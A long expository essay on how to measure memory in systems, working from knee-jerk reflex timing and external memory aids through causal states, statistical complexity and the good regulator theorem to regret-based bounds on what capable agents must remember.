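The knee jerk, a standard example of a reflex, takes time. Khatun, Kristinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) struck the tendon below the kneecap in 40 healthy people and recorded the electrical activity of a thigh muscle 1,600 times a second (*Assessing neuromuscular system via patellar tendon reflex analysis using EMG*). The muscle began to respond after an average of 17.7 milliseconds in people under 30 and 20.9 milliseconds in people over 50. In both groups the activity ended after about 78 milliseconds.

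At that sampling rate, a young person's muscle starts to respond about 28 samples after the strike. If each sample is a time step, the output depends on an input from 28 steps ago, so the reflex has positive history dependence. This result is correct, because the body does carry something forward during those steps, but what it carries is nerve impulses travelling to the spinal cord and back, which few people would call a memory.

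A longer time step only partly helps. If steps last 100 milliseconds and strikes occur at random points within them, the response runs over into the next step about 78% of the time. With one-second steps, it still does so about 8% of the time. Starting a new step at each strike works better. Khatun and colleagues cut their recordings into one segment per strike, with strikes about 15 to 20 seconds apart. If each segment is a time step, the knee jerk is reactive as long as earlier strikes don't change the response to the current one.

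The minimum step also depends on what the observer treats as the output. *Biceps femoris late latency responses and the “notching sign” in spasticity* reports that, in healthy people, the muscle responds electrically 17.9 milliseconds after a tap on the same tendon, but the joint doesn't move until 51.5 milliseconds after the tap. A 40-millisecond step that began with the tap would include the start of the electrical response but not the start of the movement.

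A time step can separate reflexes from voluntary reactions only by their speed. According to *Increased Ankle Plantar Flexor Stiffness Is Associated With Reduced Mechanical Response*, the fastest stretch reflex at the ankle begins after around 40 milliseconds in adults, while a voluntary reaction takes around 100. The researchers therefore counted muscle activity as a reflex only if it occurred 22 to 100 milliseconds after they began to move the ankle. With steps of 100 milliseconds that start at the stimulus, the reflex would count as reactive and most voluntary reactions as dependent on the past. But a reflex that had to travel along a much longer nerve would also count as dependent on the past, and a step of one second would make both kinds of response reactive.

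Even when a digital system's clock is used as the time step, someone still has to decide whether a delay of one tick counts as memory. Garnier, Aussaguès and colleagues (2011), in *On the reaction time of some synchronous systems*, model systems that change only when a shared clock ticks. In their model the output depends on the internal state alone, so an input cannot affect the output until the next tick. Any such system that responds to its inputs therefore depends on the past, including one that merely passes each input on.

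Very short time steps create another problem, because most physical outputs change gradually. A leg hardly moves in a microsecond, so its position a microsecond ago predicts its present position almost perfectly, whatever the nervous system is doing. *Characterising information-theoretic storage and transfer in continuous time processes* (2018) deals with this kind of problem by dividing active information storage into the use of memory, which builds up over time at some rate, and an instantaneous capacity to predict. The memory part is zero for a Markov process, whose past adds nothing to a prediction made from its present value.

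The best practical solution may be to measure history dependence at several time steps and report how long it lasts. In the knee jerk, the dependence disappears when each step starts at a strike and lasts longer than about 80 milliseconds. In the lamp with the push switch, it persists even with steps of an hour, because the number of presses in the last hour determines whether the lamp is on only if one also knows whether it was on an hour ago. An observer who wants to exclude signals in transit should choose, before seeing the result, a step longer than the slowest route from input to output.

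### Where the system ends

People often keep information outside their heads. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, mention grocery lists, a string tied round a finger, and a book left by the door as a reminder to take it to work. They gave artificial agents a similar aid, a set of bits that an agent could change by its actions and observe along with its surroundings.

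In one of their tasks, a cart has to travel back and forth between an unloading point and a loading point, but cannot see whether it is loaded. Between the two points, its surroundings look the same in both directions. A single bit solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point, clears it at the loading point, and goes right or left according to its value. If the system's boundary excludes the bit, the bit is part of the present input and history dependence is 0. If the boundary includes the bit, the present input between the two points no longer determines which way the cart goes. The direction then depends on the past, and history dependence is 1 bit.

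The same applies to the Atari networks. Dann and colleagues counted the three older frames as memory, but if an observer counts all four frames as the present input, history dependence is 0 for all 49 games.

The boundary is harder to draw when the store is part of the agent's body. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to reproduce the interval between two flashes on a screen, which ranged from 167 to 1,667 milliseconds, by waiting that long before looking at a target. One kind of agent had a recurrent network, in which activity can persist from one moment to the next, and performed almost perfectly. The researchers found a counter in its activity that rose between the flashes and fell during the wait.

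Another kind of agent had a feed-forward network that kept no information from one moment to the next. It also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking reflected how much time had passed. When the second flash came, it switched to another path, which led to the target. Deverett and colleagues call this strategy "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the process by which animals such as termites coordinate through the changes they make to their surroundings.

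The network alone is reactive, because the view from the present gaze position is its input. If the system also includes the eye, the direction of gaze is an internal state. An observer of a person or a rat would normally include the eyes. Deverett and colleagues also cite a study in which rats timed an interval by going through a fixed routine of movements. In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) make a more general argument. They studied agents whose controllers respond only to their present inputs, in tasks such as telling objects apart. The agents' behaviour was not reactive, because it depended on their recent interactions with their surroundings. They concluded that one cannot deduce the properties of such behaviour from the controller alone.

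Slime moulds use both kinds of store. Tubes near a food source thicken, which *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes as a physical memory of where the food was. The organism also leaves slime behind as it moves, and *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* suggests that this may help it avoid places it has already explored. Most observers would count the tubes as part of the organism and the slime as part of its surroundings, but both carry information that affects where the organism goes next.

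In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much an agent can save by using its surroundings as a memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation occurred earlier. For example, if a reader always folds the corner of a page when she stops, she can infer from seeing a folded page that she has seen it unfolded. They proved that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove at least one observation from it without losing any information about the next observation.

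They then trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with and without a visible path. The simpler agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. Without a path, agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal. With the shortest path marked, agents with only 16 weights earned more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved. In one comparison, this trail significantly reduced the number of weights needed.

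These results show that marks in the environment can make a task easier for a small agent, but they are weaker evidence about memory. All the agents acted on the present observation alone, so their weights were part of a fixed rule for responding to pictures and did not record what had just happened. In the simpler agents, fewer weights also meant a smaller field of view. The agents also passed the researchers' test for external memory even when the marks were geometric landmarks that the experimenters had placed on the grid, which hold no record of where the agent has been. The fading trail is the clearest case of storage, because the agent writes it and later reads it. The trail counts as an internal state if the system is taken to include the grid, and otherwise as an input.

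As with Ashby's magnetic tape, either boundary is acceptable as long as the argument uses the same one throughout. It would be a mistake, for instance, to count a notebook's contents as part of a person's memory but treat a robot's trail as part of the room.

### Intervening on the past

An experimenter can choose a system's inputs, while a passive observer sees only the inputs that occur. Garnier and colleagues begin with a box that has two buttons, A and B, and ask whether pressing A has any effect. If the output changes after A is pressed, that proves little, because it may have been about to change anyway. Seeing no change also proves little, because the effect may come later.

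Their solution is to take two identical copies of the box, press A on one and B on the other, and then give both the same inputs. They first assume that the box involves no randomness, so any later difference in output must come from the different first presses. If the outputs differ when both boxes have the same present input, something inside them has carried the effect of the first press forward. For a system that behaves partly at random, the experimenter can repeat this over many runs, choosing the early input by coin toss and keeping all later inputs the same in every run. The plain mutual information between the early input and the present output is then enough to show the effect, because a present input that never varies cannot be correlated with anything.

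Choosing the inputs avoids several of the errors of passive observation. When a visitor always repeated their first press, the record could not show the effect of the lamp's latch. An experimenter who tosses a coin to decide the first press, and never presses the second time, will find that the lamp is on exactly when there was a first press. Fixing the present input also ensures that it occurs often enough for a valid statistical test, whereas it may be too rare in a recording of natural behaviour.

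Random assignment also protects against inputs that the observer has overlooked. Suppose a street lamp comes on whenever its sensor detects darkness, and an observer records only the passing traffic. Earlier traffic will help predict whether the lamp is on, even when the present traffic is known, because a long quiet spell usually means it is night. The observer might conclude that the lamp stores information about past traffic. An experimenter who sent cars past at random times would find that they had no effect on the lamp.

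But random assignment does not solve the boundary problem, because the early input may leave a mark outside the system that becomes part of its present input. If an experimenter sends two agents along different routes, they will see different trails, so their present inputs will differ. To hold the present input fixed, the experimenter must also erase the trails or make them identical. If the effect of the earlier route then disappears, the information was in the trail, but if the effect remains, the agent was carrying some of the information.

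Interventions on inputs cannot reveal a state that inputs don't affect. Changing the inputs will not change the randomly coloured lamp's colour or stop the beacon flashing at every third step. An experimenter has to look at past outputs to find these states. Independent randomness in each copy also makes comparing two copies less reliable, because one lamp may be red and the other green regardless of their inputs. Only a consistent difference over many pairs shows that the input had an effect.

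An intervention can also fail because the experimenter tries the wrong inputs. Garnier and colleagues give an example of two boxes that have received different first presses. The boxes behave identically as long as the experimenter then presses only B, but differ as soon as the experimenter presses A. A box with two buttons might change its behaviour only after one particular sequence of 20 presses, out of more than a million possible ones. A single well-chosen experiment can show that a system has an internal state, but no limited set of experiments on a closed box can show that it has none, unless the experimenter knows something about how complicated the box could be.

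Nobody can make two identical copies of a person or animal, so the experimenter has to test the same individual repeatedly, and if it has a memory, each trial may affect the next. Khatun and colleagues blindfolded their participants so that they could not anticipate the hammer, but someone struck at roughly regular intervals might still learn to expect it. Putting the trials in random order stops such effects from consistently favouring one condition, but it also makes the responses more variable, so a small effect of the past is harder to detect.

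## How much a system stores and how the store is organised

History dependence sets a minimum on the number of states a system needs, but this minimum can be far too low. One output can't give more information about the past than it contains:

I(A_t; H_t | X_t) ≤ H(A_t | X_t) ≤ log₂ (number of possible outputs).

If an agent has eight possible actions, history dependence cannot imply more than eight states, however much the agent stores.

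### Three devices with one bit of history dependence

Three devices receive bits decided by fair coin tosses. A one-step delay outputs the bit that arrived one step ago, and a 20-step delay outputs the bit that arrived 20 steps ago. The third device is a store with 20 numbered slots, each holding one bit. Each input to the store is a randomly chosen slot number and a new bit. The store outputs the bit in that slot and replaces it with the new one.

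Once the devices have filled up, each has a history dependence of 1 bit, because the present input leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output and the past removes it. But the devices need very different amounts of memory. The 20-step delay always holds 20 bits that it has not yet output, so it needs a separate state for each of their 2²⁰ possible combinations. The store also needs 2²⁰ states, because the next input may select any slot.

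| Device | History dependence | Memory needed | States needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step delay | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| 20-step delay | 1 bit | 20 bits | 1,048,576 |
| 20-slot store | 1 bit | 20 bits | 1,048,576 |

With n steps or n slots in place of 20, history dependence stays at 1 bit while the memory needed is n bits.

Dann and colleagues split history dependence by distance into the past, which distinguishes the three devices. L₁ is 1 bit for the one-step delay, and L₂₀ is 1 bit for the 20-step delay. For the store, L₁ is 0.05 bits, because there is one chance in 20 that the previous input used the slot that the present input names, and each later term is 5% smaller than the one before. But the terms add up to 1 bit for every device, so they don't measure how much each device stores.

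How far back an observer must look to predict a system's output does not determine how much the system stores. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes a device that copies its input if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and inverts it if the number is odd. An observer who sees only the inputs may have to look back arbitrarily far to predict the output, but the device needs only two states, one for even and one for odd.

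### Grouping histories by their consequences

To find the full size of a store, an observer has to consider everything the device might do later. Two histories are distinguishable if some sequence of later inputs would make the device give different outputs after one than after the other. Since the 1950s, automata theorists, who study machines with a limited number of states, have grouped together histories that no sequence of inputs can distinguish.

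If the device involves no randomness, the number of groups is the smallest number of states that can reproduce its behaviour. With fewer states, two distinguishable histories would leave the device in the same state, and the same later inputs would produce the same outputs after both.

One state per group is also enough. For any next input, histories in the same group lead to the same output and move to the same group. If an input moved two of them to different groups, that input followed by a sequence that distinguishes the new groups would have distinguished the original histories. The old group and the latest input therefore determine the new group, so the device does not need the rest of its history.

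This count equals memory capacity, except that it also includes states that only keep time, such as the three states of the beacon that flashes every third step.

The history of a store with two slots is a list of inputs, such as "slot 1, bit 1; slot 2, bit 0; slot 1, bit 0". Only the latest bit sent to each slot can affect a later output, so the possible histories fall into at most four groups.

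| Latest bits sent to slots 1 and 2 | Output if the next input names slot 1 | Output if the next input names slot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row of outputs is different, so the four groups are distinct. An observer can try only one next input after the history in each run, so filling in a row takes two runs with the same history, or two copies of the store.

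A two-step delay also has four groups, one for each combination of its last two inputs, but telling them all apart requires comparing the next two outputs. After the inputs 0, 0 and after the inputs 0, 1, the next output is 0, and only the output after that differs. An observer who compared histories by their next output alone would find two groups.

With a 20-step delay, each further output doubles the number of groups until there are 2²⁰. With the 20-slot store, the next output is enough to separate all the groups, provided the observer considers every slot the next input might name. A single output therefore misses most of what either system stores. The rest of the delay's contents come out later, and the rest of the store's contents are in slots the input didn't name.

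### Causal states

When outputs are partly random, the observer has to compare probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, did this for processes that produce a series of observations without receiving input. They put two histories in the same group, which they called a causal state, if both give the same probabilities for every possible future.

Barnett and Crutchfield extended the definition of causal states to systems with inputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all later outputs under every sequence of later inputs. Because the definition covers every input sequence, the states describe only the device. If it used the probabilities of later outputs given one visitor's habits, the states would depend partly on the visitor.

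Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states predict the future as well as complete histories do, and that no other grouping of histories predicts as well with less information. If a group mixed histories from two causal states, its prediction would be an average of two different sets of probabilities, which is more uncertain than the separate predictions are on average. Any other grouping that predicts equally well can therefore only divide causal states further, which never reduces the information stored. Barnett and Crutchfield proved the corresponding results for systems with inputs.

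Dann and colleagues distinguished their memory states from this approach on the grounds that their memory has to be updated step by step and only has to predict the agent's actions. The first property is not a difference. Causal states can also be updated step by step, because Shalizi and Crutchfield had shown that the present causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. The second property is a difference for a process without inputs, whose causal states must predict everything the observer records. It is not a difference for Barnett and Crutchfield's causal states, which have to predict only the outputs.

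*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats predicting a process as equivalent to reproducing it, and so takes the information in its causal states as the minimum needed to reproduce it. This fails for some devices that toss hidden coins. One such device has two states, "waiting" and "ready". When waiting, it outputs 1 and tosses a coin to decide whether to become ready. When ready, it tosses a coin to decide whether to output 1 and stay ready, or output 0 and go back to waiting.

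An observer who sees a 0 knows that the device is now waiting. After k further 1s, the probability that it is ready is k/(k + 1), so the probability that the next output is 0 is half of that. As k increases from 0, this probability takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, never repeating. The process therefore has infinitely many causal states, although two internal states are enough to produce it. The number of causal states is the minimum number of internal states only among devices whose state an observer can work out from the record, a condition that Dann and colleagues include in their definition of memory capacity.

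### Statistical complexity and excess entropy

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states. When the inputs are coin tosses, it is 1 bit for the one-step delay and 20 bits each for the 20-step delay and the 20-slot store.

The statistical complexity of a device with inputs depends on what those inputs are. Barnett and Crutchfield show that for the one-step delay it equals the entropy of a single input. This is 1 bit for fair coin tosses, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for an input that never changes, although the device has two causal states in all three cases. Barnett and Crutchfield therefore also define a measure for the device itself, the highest statistical complexity that any input process can produce. This maximum is never more than the logarithm of the number of causal states, and it can be less because some devices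 can't be made to spend equal time in every state.

Excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of a process. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* notes that researchers keep reintroducing this quantity under other names, including "predictive information" and "stored information". The name "stored information" is misleading, because a process may have to store far more than its excess entropy.

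Excess entropy can't exceed statistical complexity, because the past gives information about the future only through the present causal state, and a state can't carry more information than its entropy. The two measures are equal only if someone who saw the whole future could work out the present causal state with certainty.

Barnett and Crutchfield compare two processes that produce 0s and 1s. In the Golden Mean Process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. In the Even Process, 1s come only in blocks of even length. Each process has two causal states and a statistical complexity of about 0.918 bits. The excess entropy of the Even Process is also 0.918 bits, because the number of 1s before the next 0 can be used to tell whether the current block has had an even or odd number of 1s so far. The excess entropy of the Golden Mean Process is about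 0.25 bits. If its next output is 1, its last output could have been 0 or 1, and no later output can be used to tell which.

A system's statistical complexity can be far larger than its excess entropy. Suppose a music player chooses at random from 1,024 songs but never plays the same song twice in a row. Its causal state is the last song it played. All 1,024 songs are equally common, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. But knowing the last song rules out only that song as the next one, which reduces the uncertainty from 10 bits to log₂ 1,023, or about 9.9986 bits. Once the next song is known, the last song gives no further information about later songs. The excess entropy is therefore about 0.0014 bits, some 7,000 times smaller than the statistical complexity. The player's history dependence is also about 0.0014 bits. From that figure alone, an observer could conclude only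 that the player has at least two states.

Unlike statistical complexity, excess entropy is a lower bound on how much any device that produces the process must store, even if the device uses hidden randomness, because the past can affect the future only through the device's current state.

For systems with inputs, the corresponding measure is the information that past inputs and outputs give about all later outputs when the later inputs are known. Suppose the 20-slot store wiped itself and stopped working after answering one question. An observer could then learn at most 1 bit of its contents from any run. Yet the store would need all 2²⁰ states until the question arrived, because the question could be about any slot. To discover this, an experimenter would have to load the same contents into many copies and ask each copy about a different slot.

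### What the present action needs and what must be kept for later

A system may also need to store information while its behaviour does not depend on the past. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, describe a robot that briefly sees which of two sides of an object to grasp and which of two places to put it in, then waits before acting. The robot behaves the same way during the wait in all four cases, so history dependence is 0. But it has to store 2 bits during the wait, 1 bit from the grasp to the placement, and none afterwards.

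Li and colleagues distinguish the present requirement from the recurrent requirement. The present requirement is the information about the past, beyond what the present observation gives, that determines the current action. For a deterministic robot, this equals history dependence. The recurrent requirement also includes information needed for later actions. The difference between the two is the robot's anticipatory memory, which is 2 bits during the first wait.

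The recurrent requirement leaves out anything the robot will see again before needing it. If a display will show the correct place again just before the robot puts the object down, the robot doesn't have to remember the place. Li and colleagues therefore call two histories compatible if they require the same behaviour now and after every continuation that could follow both. Two histories with different correct places will lead to different displays, so they have no continuation in common once the display appears, and the robot can store them as one.

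Causal states always divide histories into one definite set of groups, but there may be more than one way to group compatible histories. Suppose three histories are equally likely, and the first and third can lead to the same scene but require different actions there. The second never leads to that scene. A robot can then use the same state for the second history and either one of the others, but it needs different states for the first and third. Both groupings need only two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and have the same entropy of about 0.92 bits, so the behaviour does not determine which histories the robot treats alike.

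Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to imitate an expert. Inside each robot, only a code with a limited number of possible values could carry information from one moment to the next. The researchers checked that the code contained enough information for the task, then measured its entropy. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the expert's choices never depended on the mass. The codes carried no more than 0.10 bits during the grasp, although the robots' histories contained information about the mass.

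In the task with two delayed decisions, 32 robots received extra training to predict those decisions. Their codes held 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 bit after it. A code good enough for the task must hold at least 2 bits before the grasp, so these codes held almost nothing more than they needed at that stage.

Other robots kept information they no longer needed. In a standard memory test, an agent sees several bits, waits, and at the last step learns which bit to report. It needs to store all the bits until the question appears, and then only the one requested. After the question appeared, successful codes still held an average of 1.91 bits when there were two to remember and 2.69 bits when there were three, although 1 bit would have been enough. Li and colleagues point out that training could reward forgetting only at that last step. So even when the minimum a task requires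 is known exactly, a particular system may store more.

Examining a system's internal states can also give the wrong figure for how much it stores. In a task that required 2 bits, a code read from one network contained only 1.06 bits, because the network carried the rest forward in other activity that was not measured.

### Why labelled retrieval needs a growing store

The memory test and the 20-slot store both require a system to keep every item because any of them might be requested. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) calculate how much memory such tasks require. They group histories that require the same outputs for every allowed sequence of later inputs, then take the logarithm of the number of groups. This applies the automata-theory count to a task instead of a device.

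Suppose a system receives m labelled values of b bits each and must then report the value for any label it is asked about. There are 2^(mb) possible lists of values, and any two of them differ on at least one label, so a question about that label would distinguish them. The system therefore needs mb bits. If it only has to report the largest value so far, or is told at the start which label it will be asked about, b bits are enough however many values arrive. The memory required therefore depends on the range of possible questions as well as the amount of data.

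Mehrotra and colleagues tested agents based on large language models while limiting how many records each agent could see at once. In one task, an agent received 16 records, each a labelled value, and then answered 48 questions about them. It answered 99.7% of the questions correctly with room for all 16 records, but only 9.2% with room for two. It still correctly answered nearly all questions about the records it could see.

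In a related task, the researchers gave agents the missing value before they answered. Accuracy on the affected questions rose to 100%, compared with 11.3% when they added nothing and 0% when they added an irrelevant value of the same length. These experiments show that the missing information caused the errors. They don't measure how much the models could store, because the researchers set the limit.

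The figure of mb bits applies to a system that must answer every possible question correctly. A smaller store can do well on average if some questions are much more common than others. When demand was uneven, a store with room for four records had the needed record 49% of the time if it kept the most frequently requested ones, compared with 11% under a fixed rule. When all questions were equally common, adapting to past requests gave no advantage.

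### Size and organisation

The number of states a device has and its statistical complexity don't determine how its store is organised. For example, a device that has exactly four states and spends equal time in each has a statistical complexity of 2 bits. It could be a two-step delay, which releases bits in the order they arrived, like a queue. It could be a two-slot store, in which either bit can be replaced or retrieved separately. Or it could be a counter that restarts after every fourth press and lights a lamp when it returns to zero.

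The delay, the store and the counter differ in how inputs change their state. Any two inputs to the delay replace everything it holds. An input to the store changes at most one slot, so the other slot can keep its bit indefinitely. Pressing the counter's button destroys no information, because three more presses undo it. If the delay had 20 steps and the store had 20 slots, the delay would lose each bit after 20 inputs, while the store could keep a bit through a million inputs to other slots.

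Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the changes that observations produce in causal states form a monoid. This is a collection of operations that includes "no change" and in which carrying out one operation after another always gives an operation in the collection. Applying the same idea to input sequences shows that the three devices have monoids of different sizes:

- The two-step delay has seven operations: no change, one for each of the two possible single inputs, and one for each of the four states that longer sequences can leave behind.
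- The two-slot store has nine, because a sequence of inputs can leave each slot unchanged, set it to 0 or set it to 1.
- The counter has four, which move it forward by zero, one, two or three places.

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes a process's information as stored in its causal states, and its architecture as those states together with the transitions between them. Knowing the transitions can rule out many kinds of organisation that would be possible given only the number of states.

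Organisation can also affect how well a system uses what it stores. Mehrotra and colleagues compared language-model agents that kept records as labelled entries with agents that kept them as text notes. Both used the same rule for discarding records, but the agents with labelled entries were 26 to 33 percentage points more accurate.

The full set of transitions describes only how the contents respond to inputs. A 20-step delay could move its bits along a row of 20 cells, or leave each bit in place and move a pointer from cell to cell. The pointer design is a 20-slot store that steps through its slots in rotation. Both designs give the same output after every sequence of inputs, so the word "queue" describes the order in which bits come out, not how the device holds them.

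Whether the states form a map depends partly on what lies outside the device. The four-state counter could track someone's position in a ring of four rooms if each press meant that the person had moved to the next room. If the presses came from a doorbell instead, the states and transitions would be the same, but they would not be a map of anything. If the room-tracking counter also used its state to predict what the person would see after another step, it would have something closer to a model of the rooms, and it could still have only four states.

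## What successful behaviour requires a system to remember

History dependence shows that a system stores something, but not what the stored information is about. An observer who also knows that the system succeeds at a task can infer more about what it stores, because success requires its outputs to correlate with particular facts about its surroundings.

Suppose two lamps flash at the entrance to a maze. The first flashes on the side where the food is, and the second flashes left or right at random. Later, a rat has to turn left or right at a junction that looks and smells the same on every run. One rat always turns to the side where the first lamp flashed, and another always follows the second lamp. Each rat has a history dependence of 1 bit at the junction. But the first rat finds the food every time and the second only half the time, so only the first rat's success requires stored information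 about the food.

If W is the side where the food lies, the data processing inequality gives

I(A_t; W | X_t) ≤ I(M_t; W | X_t),

provided that the food's position can affect the turn only through what the rat senses at the junction and what it has stored. If both sides are equally common, a rat that turns the right way 90% of the time must store at least about 0.53 bits about the food.

A single task like this establishes one fact about what the rat stores. Several researchers have argued that success over a wide range of tasks or disturbances requires a system to store much more, up to a model of its surroundings.

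### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. One of their examples is a cow's nervous system, which senses cold air at the skin and raises heat production before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, given how often each condition of the regulated system occurs.

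The theorem states that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum always makes the same response to the same condition. Its response is therefore a function of the condition, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

To prove it, they suppose that a regulator responds to the same condition in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it gave the response with the more common outcome more often, the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the regulator is not optimal. For example, changing the probabilities of two outcomes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator can still vary its response to a condition if all the responses lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those responses for each condition leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function of the condition.

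Conant and Ashby's theorem is a weak basis for claims about internal models, because its proof doesn't involve the inside of the regulator. A cow whose heat production depended only on its present skin temperature could satisfy the theorem, even though it would be a reactive system. Conant and Ashby note that their variables may depend on earlier times, so the theorem also covers regulators with memory, but it doesn't require memory.

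The function can be constant. A brick holding a door open does the same thing whatever the wind does, and the outcome never varies, so by this definition the brick is a model of the wind. Low entropy is also different from success in the ordinary sense, since a control tower that made every aircraft crash would reduce the entropy of its outcomes to zero.

Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't establish its title's claim about every good regulator. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes inspiration from the idea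 of a model as an isomorphism, but finds the theorem of little use for neural networks because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reinterprets the 1970 article using computational mechanics, the theory behind causal states.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that applies to agents with internal states. An observer first decides which joint conditions of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good conditions that the pair never leaves once it starts there. They prove that the observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief about which environmental conditions are possible, with the beliefs changing consistently as the agent receives new input.

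This result holds very generally, but the observer partly chooses the beliefs, and they may be trivial. For example, a heater that is always on has one state. If it happens to keep a room warm enough, the observer can assign it one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and use it to explain why researchers have been able to build many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

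People sometimes cite the 1970 theorem in support of machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat regulates temperature effectively and nobody thinks it is conscious. The reply is sound, but it wrongly accepts that the theorem proves that a regulator has an internal model.

### Bets on what will happen next

Two papers in 2026 derived what a system must remember if it succeeds at specified tasks. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that has to bet on whether a given event will occur if it carries out a given sequence of actions. For example, a robot waiting at a drawbridge might have to bet on whether driving forward for two steps would get it across.

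Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Nayebi defines it as 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability of success any agent could have after the same history. If the robot's history implies an 80% chance of getting across, always betting on getting across would succeed 80% of the time. A robot that makes this bet only three times in four, and otherwise bets on failing to get across, succeeds 65% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.65/0.8, or about 0.19. Nayebi's theorems limit only the average regret over many histories and bets, so the agent can do badly on some of them.

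The theorem about memory compares two histories that end with the same observation. After one history the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the other it has a probability of at most ½ − γ, so the best bets are opposite. If the agent is in the same memory state after both, its average regret on this bet is at least

2γ / (1 + 2γ).

An agent that is in the same memory state after both histories must bet the same way after each, or choose at random with the same probabilities. If it bets "yes" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can only reduce its errors after one history by making more after the other. The larger γ is, the more the agent loses with each error.

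Suppose the robot heard one of two radio reports about the bridge an hour ago. It has an 80% chance of getting across after one report and a 20% chance after the other, but the bridge looks the same from where the robot is waiting. Here γ is 0.3, so a robot that has forgotten the report has an average regret of at least 0.375 on this bet. If a fifth of the test consists of such bets, its average regret over the test is at least 0.075. A robot with a lower average must sometimes be in different states after the two reports.

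If the bridge were nearly always down, a robot could do well by always betting on getting across. Nayebi calls this a pitfall of the good regulator theorem. To avoid it, he requires the test to include enough cases where "yes" is clearly the better bet and enough where "no" is. His theorem then links the stored difference to a difference in what will happen at the bridge. History dependence alone would not establish that link.

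But such bets don't require the agent to store the probabilities themselves, because it should bet "yes" whether the event has a 60% or 90% chance. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can fail to determine these probabilities.

He shows how to recover an agent's probability for an event by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery behaves as if the event's probability lies between the two. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For 10 lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

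In all these results, the agent needs to distinguish only what the tests depend on. If no test depends on the colour of the bridge, the robot does not need to remember it. Nayebi accepts this, writing that "necessity is task-relative".

Nayebi also shows that if the tests fall into separate blocks, low regret requires the memory to preserve the distinctions that each block needs. He calls this "informational modularity", but it doesn't imply that the agent has a separate part for each block, because a single number could encode all the distinctions.

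If a change in conditions reverses the best bets, the agent has to keep track of that change. Nayebi compares this tracking to emotion, but only in terms of how the agent functions, and makes no claim about experience. In the bridge example, one bit recording whether a storm had closed the bridge would be enough.

Another result is that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must divide histories into the same groups. This assumes that neither agent stores any distinction the tests don't require. Real systems may not meet that assumption; for instance, some of the robots that Li and colleagues trained kept information after it stopped being useful. Even agents that group histories identically can store the groups in completely different ways, because Nayebi defines memory as any function of the history that determines the agent's choices.

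### Acting well under unknown rules

An agent may instead have to act well in several environments with different rules, without being told which one it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues address this problem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), where they call the environments domains. The agent knows its goal and observes its present state, but has to infer the domain from experience.

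Their regret condition is stricter than Nayebi's. For every goal in every domain, the value of the agent's policy must come within a fixed margin of the best value possible in that domain, so good performance in one domain can't make up for bad performance in another. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

The theorem applies to a bottleneck, meaning a state that any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through in both of two domains. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one domain must all be bad actions in the other, and choosing a bad action must cost at least a certain amount. Yamin and colleagues prove that the agent's memory at the bottleneck must then differ between the domains by at least

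1 − η₁ − η₂.

The difference here is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two domains in the probability of any set of memory states. For each domain, η is the permitted shortfall in value divided by the product of the probability of reaching the bottleneck, the discount applied by that time, and the value lost through a bad action.

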